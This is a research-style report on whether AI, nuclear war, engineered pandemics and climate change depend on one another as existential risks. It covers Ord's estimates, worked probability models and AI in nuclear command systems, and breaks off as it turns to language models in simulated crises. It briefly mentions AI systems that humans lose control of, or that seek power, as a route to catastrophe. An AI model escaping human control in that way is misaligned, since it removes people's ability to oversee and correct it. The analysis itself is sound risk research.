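# Whether AI and other existential risks depend on each other, and whether solving one requires solving the others

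## What is claimed, and what it means for one risk to depend on another

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Writers usually list advanced artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change among the possible human-made ones, but they disagree about how these are related. Some think they all result from a single fault in the way civilisation works, which would make it futile to address any one alone. Others think that specialists can reduce each risk with its own tools, or that AI matters so much more than the rest that it should come first. This disagreement affects what people choose to work on. Someone worried about AI might go into diplomacy between Washington and Beijing if they believe the risks share a single cause, or into machine-learning research if they believe AI should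 come first.

### The terms, and how the four risks could become existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002. His later definition, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, though most writers on the subject refer only to humanity. Both usages include disasters short of extinction, such as one that left a few million survivors whose descendants could never rebuild.

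A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) suggests the death of a tenth of the world's population as a rough threshold, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of humanity, fell short of that. The paper also counts extinction as a global catastrophic risk. The narrower sense, which excludes extinction, is more useful for thinking about dependence, because a disaster that humanity survives can leave it weaker when the next one comes.

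One risk depends on another when the probability of one catastrophe, or the chance of preventing it, changes with what happens to the other. A risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe but need not be one itself. Toby Ord gave the idea its present form in *The Precipice* (2020), and his leading example is great power war, meaning direct fighting between two or more of the world's strongest states. Because dependence can involve prevention, this report also uses the term AI governance, which means the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that constrain how AI is built and used.

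AI could become an existential risk if people built systems more capable than themselves and then lost control of them. In an interview, Ord put the chance of building such systems this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance of then losing control of the future at 20 per cent (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). Multiplying the two gives his 10 per cent estimate of the risk. Besides this sudden route, Kasirzadeh describes a slower one, in which smaller AI-driven harms wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

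A nuclear war would harm countries far from the fighting mainly by cooling the planet. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and harvests would fail, so starvation could kill far more people than the explosions. The war would be existential only if the survivors never recovered, and Arnscheidt and colleagues think it is unclear whether humanity could recover from a global collapse.

Natural diseases evolve to spread, and killing the host helps them only if it helps them spread. A military programme or an apocalyptic cult could instead design a pathogen to cause mass death. For that reason, Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural ones.

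Climate change is the hardest of the four to connect to extinction. Ord looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and found that substantial areas would remain habitable, though he expected terrible suffering long before that point. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 rests mainly on the possibility that the models miss something, much as people discussing nuclear weapons overlooked nuclear winter until the early 1980s. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect climate change to cause its worst outcomes indirectly, through conflict, famine and mass displacement. If they are right, most of the danger from climate change depends on how it affects other risks.

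Ord's figures are one careful person's judgements from March 2020, so they do not reflect the AI systems that companies have built since. They are still useful for showing what each position implies.

### The competing claims

The strong claim is that humanity cannot bring any existential risk down to a tolerable level unless it brings the others down too. Its best-known advocates write about the "metacrisis", their word for the structural causes they see beneath many separate dangers. Daniel Schmachtenberger, the most prominent of them, argued briefly in a 2018 Civilization Emerging post, *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, that all human-caused existential and catastrophic risks are symptoms of two "generator functions". The first is rivalry, in which people, firms or states play win-lose games with ever more powerful technology and the damage grows until it is terminal.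 The second is fragility, in which built systems that cannot repair themselves displace the living systems they depend on, using up resources and piling up waste. He wrote that any civilisation that fails to address both "will inexorably self-terminate". A later version, which the Center for Humane Technology summarises in *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger*, adds exponential technology as a separate generator function.

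This differs slightly from the strong claim. Schmachtenberger argues that progress on pandemics and progress on climate both depend on changing what produces these risks, not on each other, and that a society that fixed one danger but left rivalry in place would soon create another. The strong claim follows only if we also assume that nothing short of this deep change can make any single risk tolerable for long. Whether such a common cause exists, and whether it has to be dealt with first, are empirical questions, and the only evidence in the post is a remark that previous civilisations failed in a related way.

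The moderate claim is that progress on one risk changes how large another is, or how hard it is to reduce, but is not required for reducing it. Ord's version comes from imagining a button that removes great power war from the coming century and leaves everything else as it is. He guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is more than one percentage point, far more than the whole risk from asteroids. His guess includes the effects of the threat of war as well as the fighting, since states also build weapons and withhold cooperation in peacetime. The exercise does not imply that the other nine-tenths can be reduced only after the great powers make peace.

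Research on the "polycrisis" offers a second version, with more attention to mechanism. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum in January 2023, where critics dismissed it as a new label for an old condition. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) tried to define it more precisely. In their model, a crisis begins when a fast trigger hits a system that slow stresses have already weakened. In the years before 2008, for instance, banks accumulated opaque securities built on overvalued housing, and the collapse of Lehman Brothers then set off a cascade of defaults. A global polycrisis exists when crises in several such systems become causally entangled and together significantly worsen humanity's prospects. Crises can become entangled because their systems share the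 same stresses, because one crisis sets off the next, or because two crises keep aggravating each other.

Lawrence and colleagues sometimes seem to defend the strong claim, as when they write that entangled crises "cannot be resolved individually". In a footnote they narrow this, denying that every crisis has a significant connection to every other and allowing that several polycrises could exist at the same time without being connected. The concept has also become milder. *A Call for An International Research Program* (Homer-Dixon, Renn and colleagues, 2021) described a global polycrisis as a single runaway failure that irreversibly degrades humanity's prospects, which comes close to an existential catastrophe. Lawrence and colleagues' 2024 definition drops the irreversibility and concerns crises that are actually happening, so it would count the Cuban missile crisis only as an acute risk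 of a crisis. Evidence about inflation, food prices and COVID-19 therefore bears on existential risk by analogy, and the analogy may fail at the larger scale.

People more often treat the risks as separable out of working habit than argue that they are. Ord describes colleagues who sort dangers into "silos", such as asteroids and pandemics, and who count someone working on asteroids as one of their own but not someone working on world peace. This habit is sound if the links between risks, even if not zero, are small enough that specialists lose little by ignoring them.

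Those who put AI first can make two different arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI accounts for most of the total existential risk. Ord's estimates support this, attributing to AI 10 of about 17 percentage points, or about three-fifths. The second is that a safe and very capable AI would provide the means to deal with the other dangers, while an unsafe one would make them irrelevant. Ord's estimates are not evidence for or against this second argument, and he does not treat AI as the only risk worth working on.

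### Kinds of dependence

"Connected" can mean at least six things, and they call for different responses.

In the simplest case, one danger triggers another. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of climate heating, which disrupts habitats and brings people into contact with unfamiliar animals, making it more likely that a virus will cross over to humans and start a pandemic. The influence runs one way, because less warming would mean fewer crossings but better vaccines would not reduce warming.

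One catastrophe can also weaken the response to another without affecting its cause. When COVID-19 spread, many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were in the middle of one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after disasters, describes how lockdowns kept workers from moving about, which hindered efforts to control the locusts, and how the two problems together strained food supplies more than either might have done alone.

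Two risks may instead have a common cause. The standard example is rivalry between states. Governments justify their nuclear arsenals by the need to deter one another, and Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute the speed of AI development largely to economic and geopolitical competition. A common cause makes two risks rise and fall together even if neither affects the other, which many diagrams of global risk obscure. A high level of one risk is then evidence about the other, but deliberately lowering one may not lower the other. If the nuclear powers dismantled their warheads but kept competing as before, the race to build AI would continue. Someone who had noticed only that nuclear tension and reckless AI development tend to occur in the same years might have expected disarmament to slow that race.

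Crowding out occurs when one problem takes attention, money or diplomatic time that another would have received. Lawrence and colleagues mention an international security crisis that diverts governments from climate action. Ord thinks climate change can itself crowd out other problems, since it occupies dedicated people and uses up some of the goodwill that states bring to cooperation. When an interviewer suggested the word "distraction", he preferred "stressor", because he thought "distraction" was too mild for something that uses up a society's capacity to solve problems. The size of the effect depends on whether the budget is fixed, and a frightening event can enlarge the budget.

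The same measure can help with two risks even if neither causes the other. Lawrence and colleagues recommend buffers in the food system in case harvests fail in several major growing regions at once, which is a danger in a warming climate. The same reserves would feed people in the first months after a nuclear war had cooled the planet. This shared benefit is a reason to build the reserves, but it is not a reason to think that solving one problem requires solving the other.

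A remedy for one problem can also do harm elsewhere. During the pandemic, governments spent heavily to keep households and firms afloat, and according to Lawrence and colleagues, that spending triggered inflation. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an example from earlier work on complex systems. If a hundred leaning ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. World trade is somewhat similar. It lets a country with a bad harvest buy food abroad, but it also exposes every importer to a failure among the few large exporters.

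Several of these effects can operate between the same two risks, and some may increase a risk while others reduce it. A security crisis may take money from climate policy while a worsening climate sharpens the conflict, and in principle one crisis can dampen another. Counting the links on a map of global risks therefore does not show their net effect. The World Economic Forum has published such maps since 2007, but Lawrence and colleagues point out that the links show only positive correlations, drawn from surveys of leaders and experts in the business community, and leave out cases where one risk makes another less likely.

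### Necessity, influence and tolerable risk

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between "requires" and "is helped by". Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rival governments have a 20 per cent chance of agreeing limits on AI while their relations are hostile and a 50 per cent chance once relations improve. Improving relations would then help AI governance more than most other things a diplomat could do. But the agreement would not require better relations, because the governments would still have a 20 per cent chance of reaching it without them.

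Lawrence and colleagues argue that crises which make each other worse must be addressed as a whole. This does not follow from mutual aggravation alone. It can also be a reason to work on one crisis at a time, since easing the first takes some pressure off the second. Their conclusion holds in one special case, which they describe elsewhere in the article, where the feedback is so strong that neither crisis can end before the other does. Solving each is then fully necessary for solving the other. Whether this is true of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change has to be shown separately for each pair.

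The strong claim is that there is no achievable future in which one danger's probability of causing existential catastrophe this century is low enough for people to accept while another's is too high. A single counterexample refutes this claim, even if many risks do depend on each other.

Deciding what counts as a genuine counterexample is harder. It has to fall within the scope of the claim, so the low risk from asteroids cannot refute Schmachtenberger, who speaks only of dangers that people create. Somebody must also have lowered the risk on purpose while the supposed precondition was still unmet, and the risk must have stayed low. The hotline between Washington and Moscow meets some of these conditions. Kennedy and Khrushchev set it up after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and it made accidental war less likely while the two countries remained bitter rivals.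 This refutes the view that no progress is possible until rivalry ends, but not the strong claim, because few people would call the nuclear risk of the following decades tolerable.

Much here depends on what "tolerable" means, and a risk can be tolerable without being eliminated. Ord infers from some 2,000 centuries of human survival that all natural risks together come to less than about 1 in 2,000 per century. Nobody has eliminated these risks, but they are no reason for despair. Humanity would have a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the next ten centuries at a steady risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, compared with about 16 per cent at a steady 1 in 6, Ord's figure for the present total risk.

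Given unlimited time, any constant risk, however small, ends in catastrophe. If "inexorably self-terminate" meant only this, the claim would be true but uninteresting, because it would apply equally to a civilisation that had no rivalry but still faced a constant risk from volcanoes. The risk could fall, however. If it began at 1 in 6 per century and halved every century, the probability of catastrophe over all future time would stay below 1 in 3. Schmachtenberger therefore has to argue that the risk cannot keep falling, because technology goes on producing new dangers and making them available to more people. His argument depends on whether specific safeguards can keep pace with new inventions while states and firms go on competing. He thinks they cannot, while the moderate claim leaves that open.

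A claim of influence has the opposite weakness. It is very hard to refute, since almost anything that matters to a society affects how well it handles danger. For the same reason, it is not very informative without an estimate of the effect's size. Ord guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 per cent to existential risk. The low end equals his estimate for climate change as a direct cause, and the high end is ten times larger. He called these very rough guesses, and they are based on reflection, not measurement. He also called the idea of risk factors dangerous, because people can use it to present whatever they already wanted to work on as a contribution to human survival.

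### What to ask of a claimed link

The claim that a great power war would set back AI governance is still too vague to test, though it may well be true.

War might wreck negotiations over AI, a race to build military AI might make war more likely, or rivalry might cause both war and the failure to negotiate. Each possibility would call for a different policy. But wars and stalled talks would tend to occur together in all three cases, so observing them together doesn't show which explanation is correct.

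The term "distraction" doesn't specify the steps by which one risk affects another. The mechanism could be that officials who handle AI talks move to other duties, that each side stops believing the other's promises, or that defence ministries obtain exemptions from rules already in force. Researchers can look for each of these separately. Where the events are too unusual for controlled comparison, Lawrence and colleagues recommend process tracing, which means following the sequence of decisions within a single case to see whether the supposed cause produced the next step.

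An estimate of the effect's size needs a unit and a baseline. It could be, for example, a change in the probability of a binding agreement by a certain year, or in government spending on testing AI systems. Without the baseline, a large effect on something that was never going to happen looks like a large loss.

Even when the size of an effect is agreed, its timing can change whether one risk is judged to depend on another. A war that suspends talks for eight months may make little difference to the climate, because emissions accumulate over decades. The same delay could matter a great deal for AI, because the systems under negotiation may have changed radically by the time talks resume. It also matters whether the effect is a delay or a permanent loss, and whether it begins with the fighting or years earlier, as states prepare for war.

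If two states at war made an agreement on AI and kept it, that would refute the claim that AI governance *requires* peace. It would not refute the weaker claim that war makes such agreements less likely. Testing the weaker claim means comparing periods or countries with and without war, and its proponents should say before looking how small a difference would change their minds.

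## How to calculate the effect of one risk on another

The arithmetic starts from the case in which there is no dependence at all. Two risks are independent if learning that one catastrophe was on its way would leave the probability of the other unchanged. Humanity comes through the century only if it survives every danger. When the risks are independent, its chance of doing so is the chance of surviving the first, multiplied by the chance of surviving the second, and so on. If the risks have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the total risk is therefore

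1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The total risk is always a little less than the sum of the separate risks, because the sum double-counts futures in which two dangers would both have been fatal.

### Ord's estimates and his total

Ord's estimates cover the next hundred years. He gave several of them in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, and the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* takes the others from the main table in *The Precipice*.

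| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
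| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

The fourth row covers a mixed group that includes lasting dystopias, nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar natural dangers are too unlikely to change the result.

For these figures, the formula gives a total of 17.8 per cent and simple addition gives 19.0 per cent. Ord's own total is lower than both, at 1 in 6, or 16.7 per cent. The difference is too small to mean much, because Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the risk from engineered pandemics were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 30, the formula would give almost exactly 1 in 6. The difference may come from rounding, or Ord may think that some of the dangers overlap.

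Using a single total also assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defends this assumption by arguing that extinction and permanent collapse both fall so far short of what humanity could achieve that the difference between them hardly matters. It makes an exception for a future full of suffering, which could be much worse than extinction.

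### When the same futures contain two dangers

Suppose that AI and engineered pandemics each had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 19 per cent, and eliminating one lowers it by 9 percentage points. If they would strike in exactly the same futures, the total is 10 per cent, and eliminating one doesn't lower it at all, because the other would still destroy humanity. If they would never strike in the same future, the total is 20 per cent, and eliminating one lowers it by 10 points.

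If the probability of each catastrophe stays fixed, a positive correlation between them lowers the total probability that at least one happens. But if one catastrophe raises the overall probability of the other, the total can rise too.

However the risks are correlated, the total cannot be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of them all, which for Ord's estimates means a range from 10 to 19 per cent. The essay *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes Ord and others for treating the risks as nearly independent. Correlation affects the total less than uncertainty about the AI estimate alone, which Ord warns could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. It matters more when estimating how much solving one risk would reduce the total. Eliminating the AI risk would lower the total by about 9 percentage points if the risks are independent, but by only about 1 point in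 the extreme case where the other catastrophes never coincide with each other and occur only in futures where AI would have been fatal anyway.

Ord is sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two disasters strike together and do what neither could do alone. Two independent events with a chance of 1 in 100 each will both happen only 1 time in 10,000, so the combination matters only if something links them. In the interview he considered a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change that would multiply the risk from pandemics by ten. The average pandemic risk is then 1.45 times what it would be without extreme warming, so the warming accounts for about three-tenths of it. For natural pandemics, that is three-tenths of 1 in 10,000, which is negligible. For engineered pandemics, it is a full percentage point. A link therefore matters most when it increases one of the large risks. Ord said that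 he had found it hard to find cases where such links add much risk, but that few people had tried and he would welcome better attempts.

Correlation also does not determine how much preventing one catastrophe would reduce the total risk. Take again the two 10 per cent risks that strike in exactly the same futures. If a third thing causes both, preventing one leaves the total risk at 10 per cent, because the other still happens. If the first catastrophe triggers the second, preventing the first removes the whole risk, even though the initial probabilities are the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between catastrophes occurring together and one causing the other. It splits the risk of a permanent disaster into a part that occurs along with some lesser AI catastrophe and a part that occurs without one. This split is valid whether or not the events are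 independent. But to say that the permanent disaster happened *through* the lesser one, we also need to explain how the lesser one contributed to it.

### Measuring a risk factor

Ord measures a risk factor's current contribution as the total existential risk at the factor's present level minus the total at its lowest possible level. For example, he imagines a button that removes great power war and nothing else. He guesses that pressing it would remove a tenth of the total risk, or 1.7 of the 16.7 percentage points.

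A second comparison, between the present level and the highest one, shows how much worse things could become. For great power war, the highest level is a century in which such a war certainly happens. The two differences can be very unequal. If a treaty keeps a danger near its lowest level, that danger adds little risk now, but losing the treaty might add a great deal. The first comparison helps people find problems to fix, while the second helps them decide whether to defend an existing safeguard.

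A factor's contribution divides up the same total risk in a different way, so it should not be added to the table of estimates. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war multiplies a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war by a 2 per cent chance that it would end humanity's potential. Even if abolishing great power war also abolished all nuclear risk, that would explain only 0.1 of the 1.7 percentage points attributed to great power war. The rest must come through the other dangers in the table, chiefly AI and engineered pandemics. Anyone who accepts both of Ord's figures must therefore believe that great power war threatens humanity's survival mainly by making other catastrophes more likely.

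Factors also overlap, so their contributions need not sum to the total risk. If a catastrophe would happen only with both a war and a collapse of AI regulation, preventing either would prevent it, so each factor's contribution equals the whole risk of that catastrophe. Ord points out that once somebody has eliminated one factor, eliminating a second will reduce the risk by less than originally calculated.

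His guess that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of existential risk can be roughly checked against his suggestion that the strain of ordinary warming on governments might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by about a tenth. Those two risks total 13.3 percentage points, and such an increase would account for 1.2 of them. This is slightly above the top of his range, which is about as close as one could expect from guesses.

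### A worked example with war and AI

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives two reasons to expect that a great power war would raise the risk from AI. Cooperation between countries and between AI laboratories may need a favourable political climate, and a breakdown in relations could speed up technological competition. Neither reason gives the size of the effect, but a simple model can show what different sizes would imply.

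Suppose that a great power war has a 30 per cent chance of happening, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent overall, and that war multiplies the AI risk by some number k. Call the AI risk in a future without war r. In a future with war it is then k times r. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by how likely each kind of future is:

0.7r + 0.3kr = 10%, so r = 10% / (0.7 + 0.3k)

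| k (how much war multiplies AI risk) | AI risk without war | AI risk with war | Points saved by ruling out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8.7% | 13.0% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.8% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.0% | 7.3 |

Ord's guess that great power war accounts for a tenth of existential risk corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.4 in this model, near the second row. The comparison is rough because his guess also covers the *threat* of war.

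All the rows below the first support the moderate claim. At k = 3, guaranteeing peace would remove more than a third of the AI risk, which few policies aimed at AI itself could reliably achieve. None of the rows shows that peace would be enough. For peace alone to bring the AI risk below 1 per cent, war would have to multiply that risk by more than 31. For peace to bring it down to 1 in 2,000, the upper limit Ord infers for all natural risks combined, the multiplier would have to be about 660.

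A high k shows that the AI risk is greater in war than in peace, but no value of k can establish the strong claim that peace is *necessary*. Suppose that k is 3 and that engineers find safeguards which cut the AI risk by nine-tenths in both war and peace. The overall AI risk then falls to 1 per cent, even though the chance of war is still 30 per cent and k is still 3. To defend the strong claim, someone would have to show that the AI risk during a war has a floor, a level below which no available safeguard can bring it. If the floor were 18.8 per cent, the figure in the third row, and the chance of war remained 30 per cent, the overall AI risk could never fall below 5.6 per cent, which most people would call intolerable. The dispute is therefore about whether safeguards can work in wartime.

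### Why solutions are worth more together

Some advocates of treating the risks as one problem argue instead that saving humanity from AI achieves little if something else destroys it anyway. The product formula shows how far they are right.

Suppose AI poses a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and all other risks together pose an independent 50 per cent risk. The chance of surviving everything is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. Eliminating the AI risk raises it to 50 per cent, a gain of 5 points. If the other risks were already gone, eliminating the AI risk would raise the chance of survival from 90 to 100 per cent, a gain of 10 points. The gain is twice as large because there is no longer a 50 per cent chance that another risk causes a catastrophe anyway. Solutions to independent existential risks are therefore what economists call complements, meaning that each makes the other more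 valuable.

When Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants in an experiment to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent does more good than raising the second to 80 per cent, because the chance of surviving both is the product of the two, which is 3.6 per cent in the first case and 3.2 per cent in the second.

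The effect is smaller when the risks are smaller. Discussing the study online, Elga gave an example with survival chances of 90 and 99 per cent. A small improvement to the first adds only a tenth more to overall survival than an equal improvement to the second. Ord's estimates give a similar result, since eliminating the AI risk raises the chance of survival by 9.1 percentage points with the other dangers present and by 10 points without them. Someone who accepts Ord's numbers and assumes the risks are independent can therefore choose between them almost as if each were the only one.

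The value of eliminating the AI risk depends almost entirely on solving the other risks only when those are nearly certain to be fatal. If they came to 99 per cent, eliminating a 10 per cent AI risk would raise the chance of survival by just a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.9 to 1 per cent. This is close to Schmachtenberger's view that if a civilisation leaves rivalry and fragility in place, making AI safe only changes what destroys it. Even here, one can solve the problem of AI without solving the others, because the AI risk itself would still have fallen to zero. The extra time might also be worth having, if people used it to reduce rivalry.

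Other dangers make it less valuable to solve an extinction risk, but they can make it more valuable to avert a catastrophe that humanity would survive. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models disasters that make people poorer instead of killing everyone. In one example, society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption to avert a disaster that would halve future consumption. If a second disaster of the same size is also coming, society would give up 40 per cent to avert the first, because a poorer population has more need of whatever it can keep.

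Although the same society would pay 40 per cent to avert either disaster alone, it would pay only 60 per cent to avert both, because paying for one solution leaves less to pay for the next. If each solution costs 35 per cent, the best policy is to avert one disaster and accept the other, even though averting either would be worth the cost on its own. The projects depend on each other because they draw on the same resources, not because one disaster causes the other.

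### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs to the war example are invented. Evidence about k would have to come from history or forecasters, and it is hard to get from either for great power war.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attempted something similar for smaller conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. They asked whether the catastrophic risk from such conflicts is within a factor of ten of the risk from great power war. They examined three routes by which smaller wars might add to this risk, which were leading to great power war, worsening catastrophic terrorism, and making people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. Where the evidence allowed, they broke a route into steps and multiplied the probabilities of the steps. They judged each step from the literature and historical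 cases, using the scale on which British intelligence analysts match phrases such as "highly unlikely" to ranges of probability. Their reasoning is therefore easier to check than a single guess. But they did not estimate the risk from great power war itself, so we cannot use their model to calculate k.

Breaking an argument into steps can distort the estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the danger from AI this way, notes that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the final estimate. Using very few steps can make the estimate too high, because it can hide how many things must go wrong together. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a mathematical paper about the survival of civilisations, provides an extreme example of how the number of steps affects the result. It assumes that the proportion of civilisations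 surviving any given threat is equally likely to be anything from none to all, which averages one half. The chance of surviving five independent threats is then about 3 per cent, and of surviving ten about 0.1 per cent. Counting pandemics made by states and pandemics made by terrorists as two threats instead of one would halve the estimated chance of survival, even though the actual danger would be the same.

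There is also little reason to think that experts estimate the inputs well. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote after seven weeks studying Ord's chapter on comparing risks, praises his mathematics for combining risks but doubts the estimates that go into it. They argue that nobody has shown forecasting to be useful more than about five years ahead, and there are no past cases of existential risks against which to check a forecaster's record.

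Double counting is easier to avoid. An estimate of AI risk for the coming century should already be an average over futures with and without war. Somebody who forgets this might take 10 per cent as the peacetime figure, triple it for war, and get an overall risk of 16 per cent. Double counting can also happen when a single disaster belongs under two headings. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* observes that Ord's 1 in 10 for AI might or might not include AI systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. If it does, adding the AI and nuclear war estimates counts part of the danger of nuclear war twice.

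Forecasters could in principle estimate k directly by giving the probability of an AI catastrophe twice, first assuming that a great power war occurs by some date and then assuming that none does. The ratio of the two probabilities would be k, but it would not isolate the effect of war, because a forecaster told that war will break out also learns something about how hostile the great powers have become and might raise the AI estimate for that reason alone.

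Suppose that war has no effect on AI risk, but that half of all possible futures are hostile, with a 50 per cent chance of war and a 15 per cent AI risk, and the other half are calm, with a 10 per cent chance of war and a 5 per cent AI risk. The overall figures are the same as before, 30 per cent for war and 10 per cent for AI. Yet a perfectly accurate forecaster would put the AI risk at 13.3 per cent if war occurs and 8.6 per cent if it does not. That makes k about 1.6, so the formula would wrongly imply that preventing war lowers the AI risk by 1.4 points.

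## Does AI make war and pandemics more likely?

Forecasters might also expect war and an AI catastrophe to occur together because they think AI makes war more likely. The worked example covered only the effect of war on AI risk, but several writers argue that AI raises the risk of nuclear war, a great power war over AI itself, and engineered pandemics. The evidence for these links varies widely. A link is *shown* if somebody has observed AI changing the danger. It is *plausible* if people already use AI in the way the mechanism requires but nobody has observed this effect. It is *speculative* if it needs technology that does not exist or decisions that no government has made.

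### AI in nuclear warning and command

A nuclear-armed state needs sensors to detect an attack, a way for its leader to consult advisers and decide, and communications to carry the order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the American rule that nuclear weapons must always be usable when the president orders it and never otherwise. AI could undermine the "never" by producing a false warning, or by hurrying a leader who would have doubted the warning given more time.

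Militaries have begun to use AI around nuclear systems, though the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use it at the critical decision points. Hays reports that US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, is exploring how AI could speed up human decisions. He considers maintenance schedules and training simulators low-risk uses. Software that sorts information for a command centre is riskier because it changes what leaders see. The worst case is a launch decision based on an automated warning that nobody can check. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found signs of AI in Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers, based partly on media and industry reports.

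Promises of human control give some protection. China and the United States affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Saalman notes that a 2025 Chinese white paper returned to a vaguer phrase about "relevant weapon systems". Trump and Xi have also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to remarks by the US Treasury Secretary reported by VOA. Hays doubts that having a human involved is enough, because people under time pressure tend to defer to machines. He compares the danger to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

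Some strategists instead see time pressure as a reason to automate nuclear response. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a state less time to respond to a first strike. The American writers Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system, though very few scholars favour automating nuclear use.

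Whether AI makes war more likely depends largely on what governments do with the time it saves. Software that analyses a warning in one minute instead of five could give a leader four more minutes to think, but the leader gains nothing if commanders come to expect a decision four minutes sooner. Military rivalry makes that expectation more likely. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He also said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war. AI could plausibly raise the risk of war, since militaries are adopting it, but nobody has shown that it has done so.

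### Whether AI could expose hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that striking first is suicidal as long as the other side keeps that ability. States protect this ability by hiding some of their missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers.

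AI might help a country find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better AI-based intelligence would make a preventive strike less risky for the attacker, so every nuclear power would worry more about losing its arsenal. Governments might then keep their forces closer to immediate launch and react to more ambiguous signs of attack. They might do this even if their weapons were still safe, as long as they feared that a rival could find them.

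*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that people expect to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

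Others expect AI to change the pace of research. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggest that advanced AI might reveal submarines and pinpoint mobile launchers. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that AI-assisted research could produce missile defences good enough to stop the few weapons that survived a first strike. Sanchez's findings are about known technologies, so they don't rule out an invention nobody has described yet or give any reason to expect one.

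Even with much better sensors, a disarming strike would be hard. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the attacker must destroy all the defender's weapons and prevent a launch while its own missiles are in flight. If five submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all five is only 59 per cent, and a single survivor could still destroy many cities. The threat to submarines is therefore speculative. The threat to mobile launchers is more plausible, because satellites can photograph them and software can already search the images.

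### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also influence a nuclear decision by advising officials. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials may still ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to assess a crisis or suggest options. Researchers have tested what such advice might look like.

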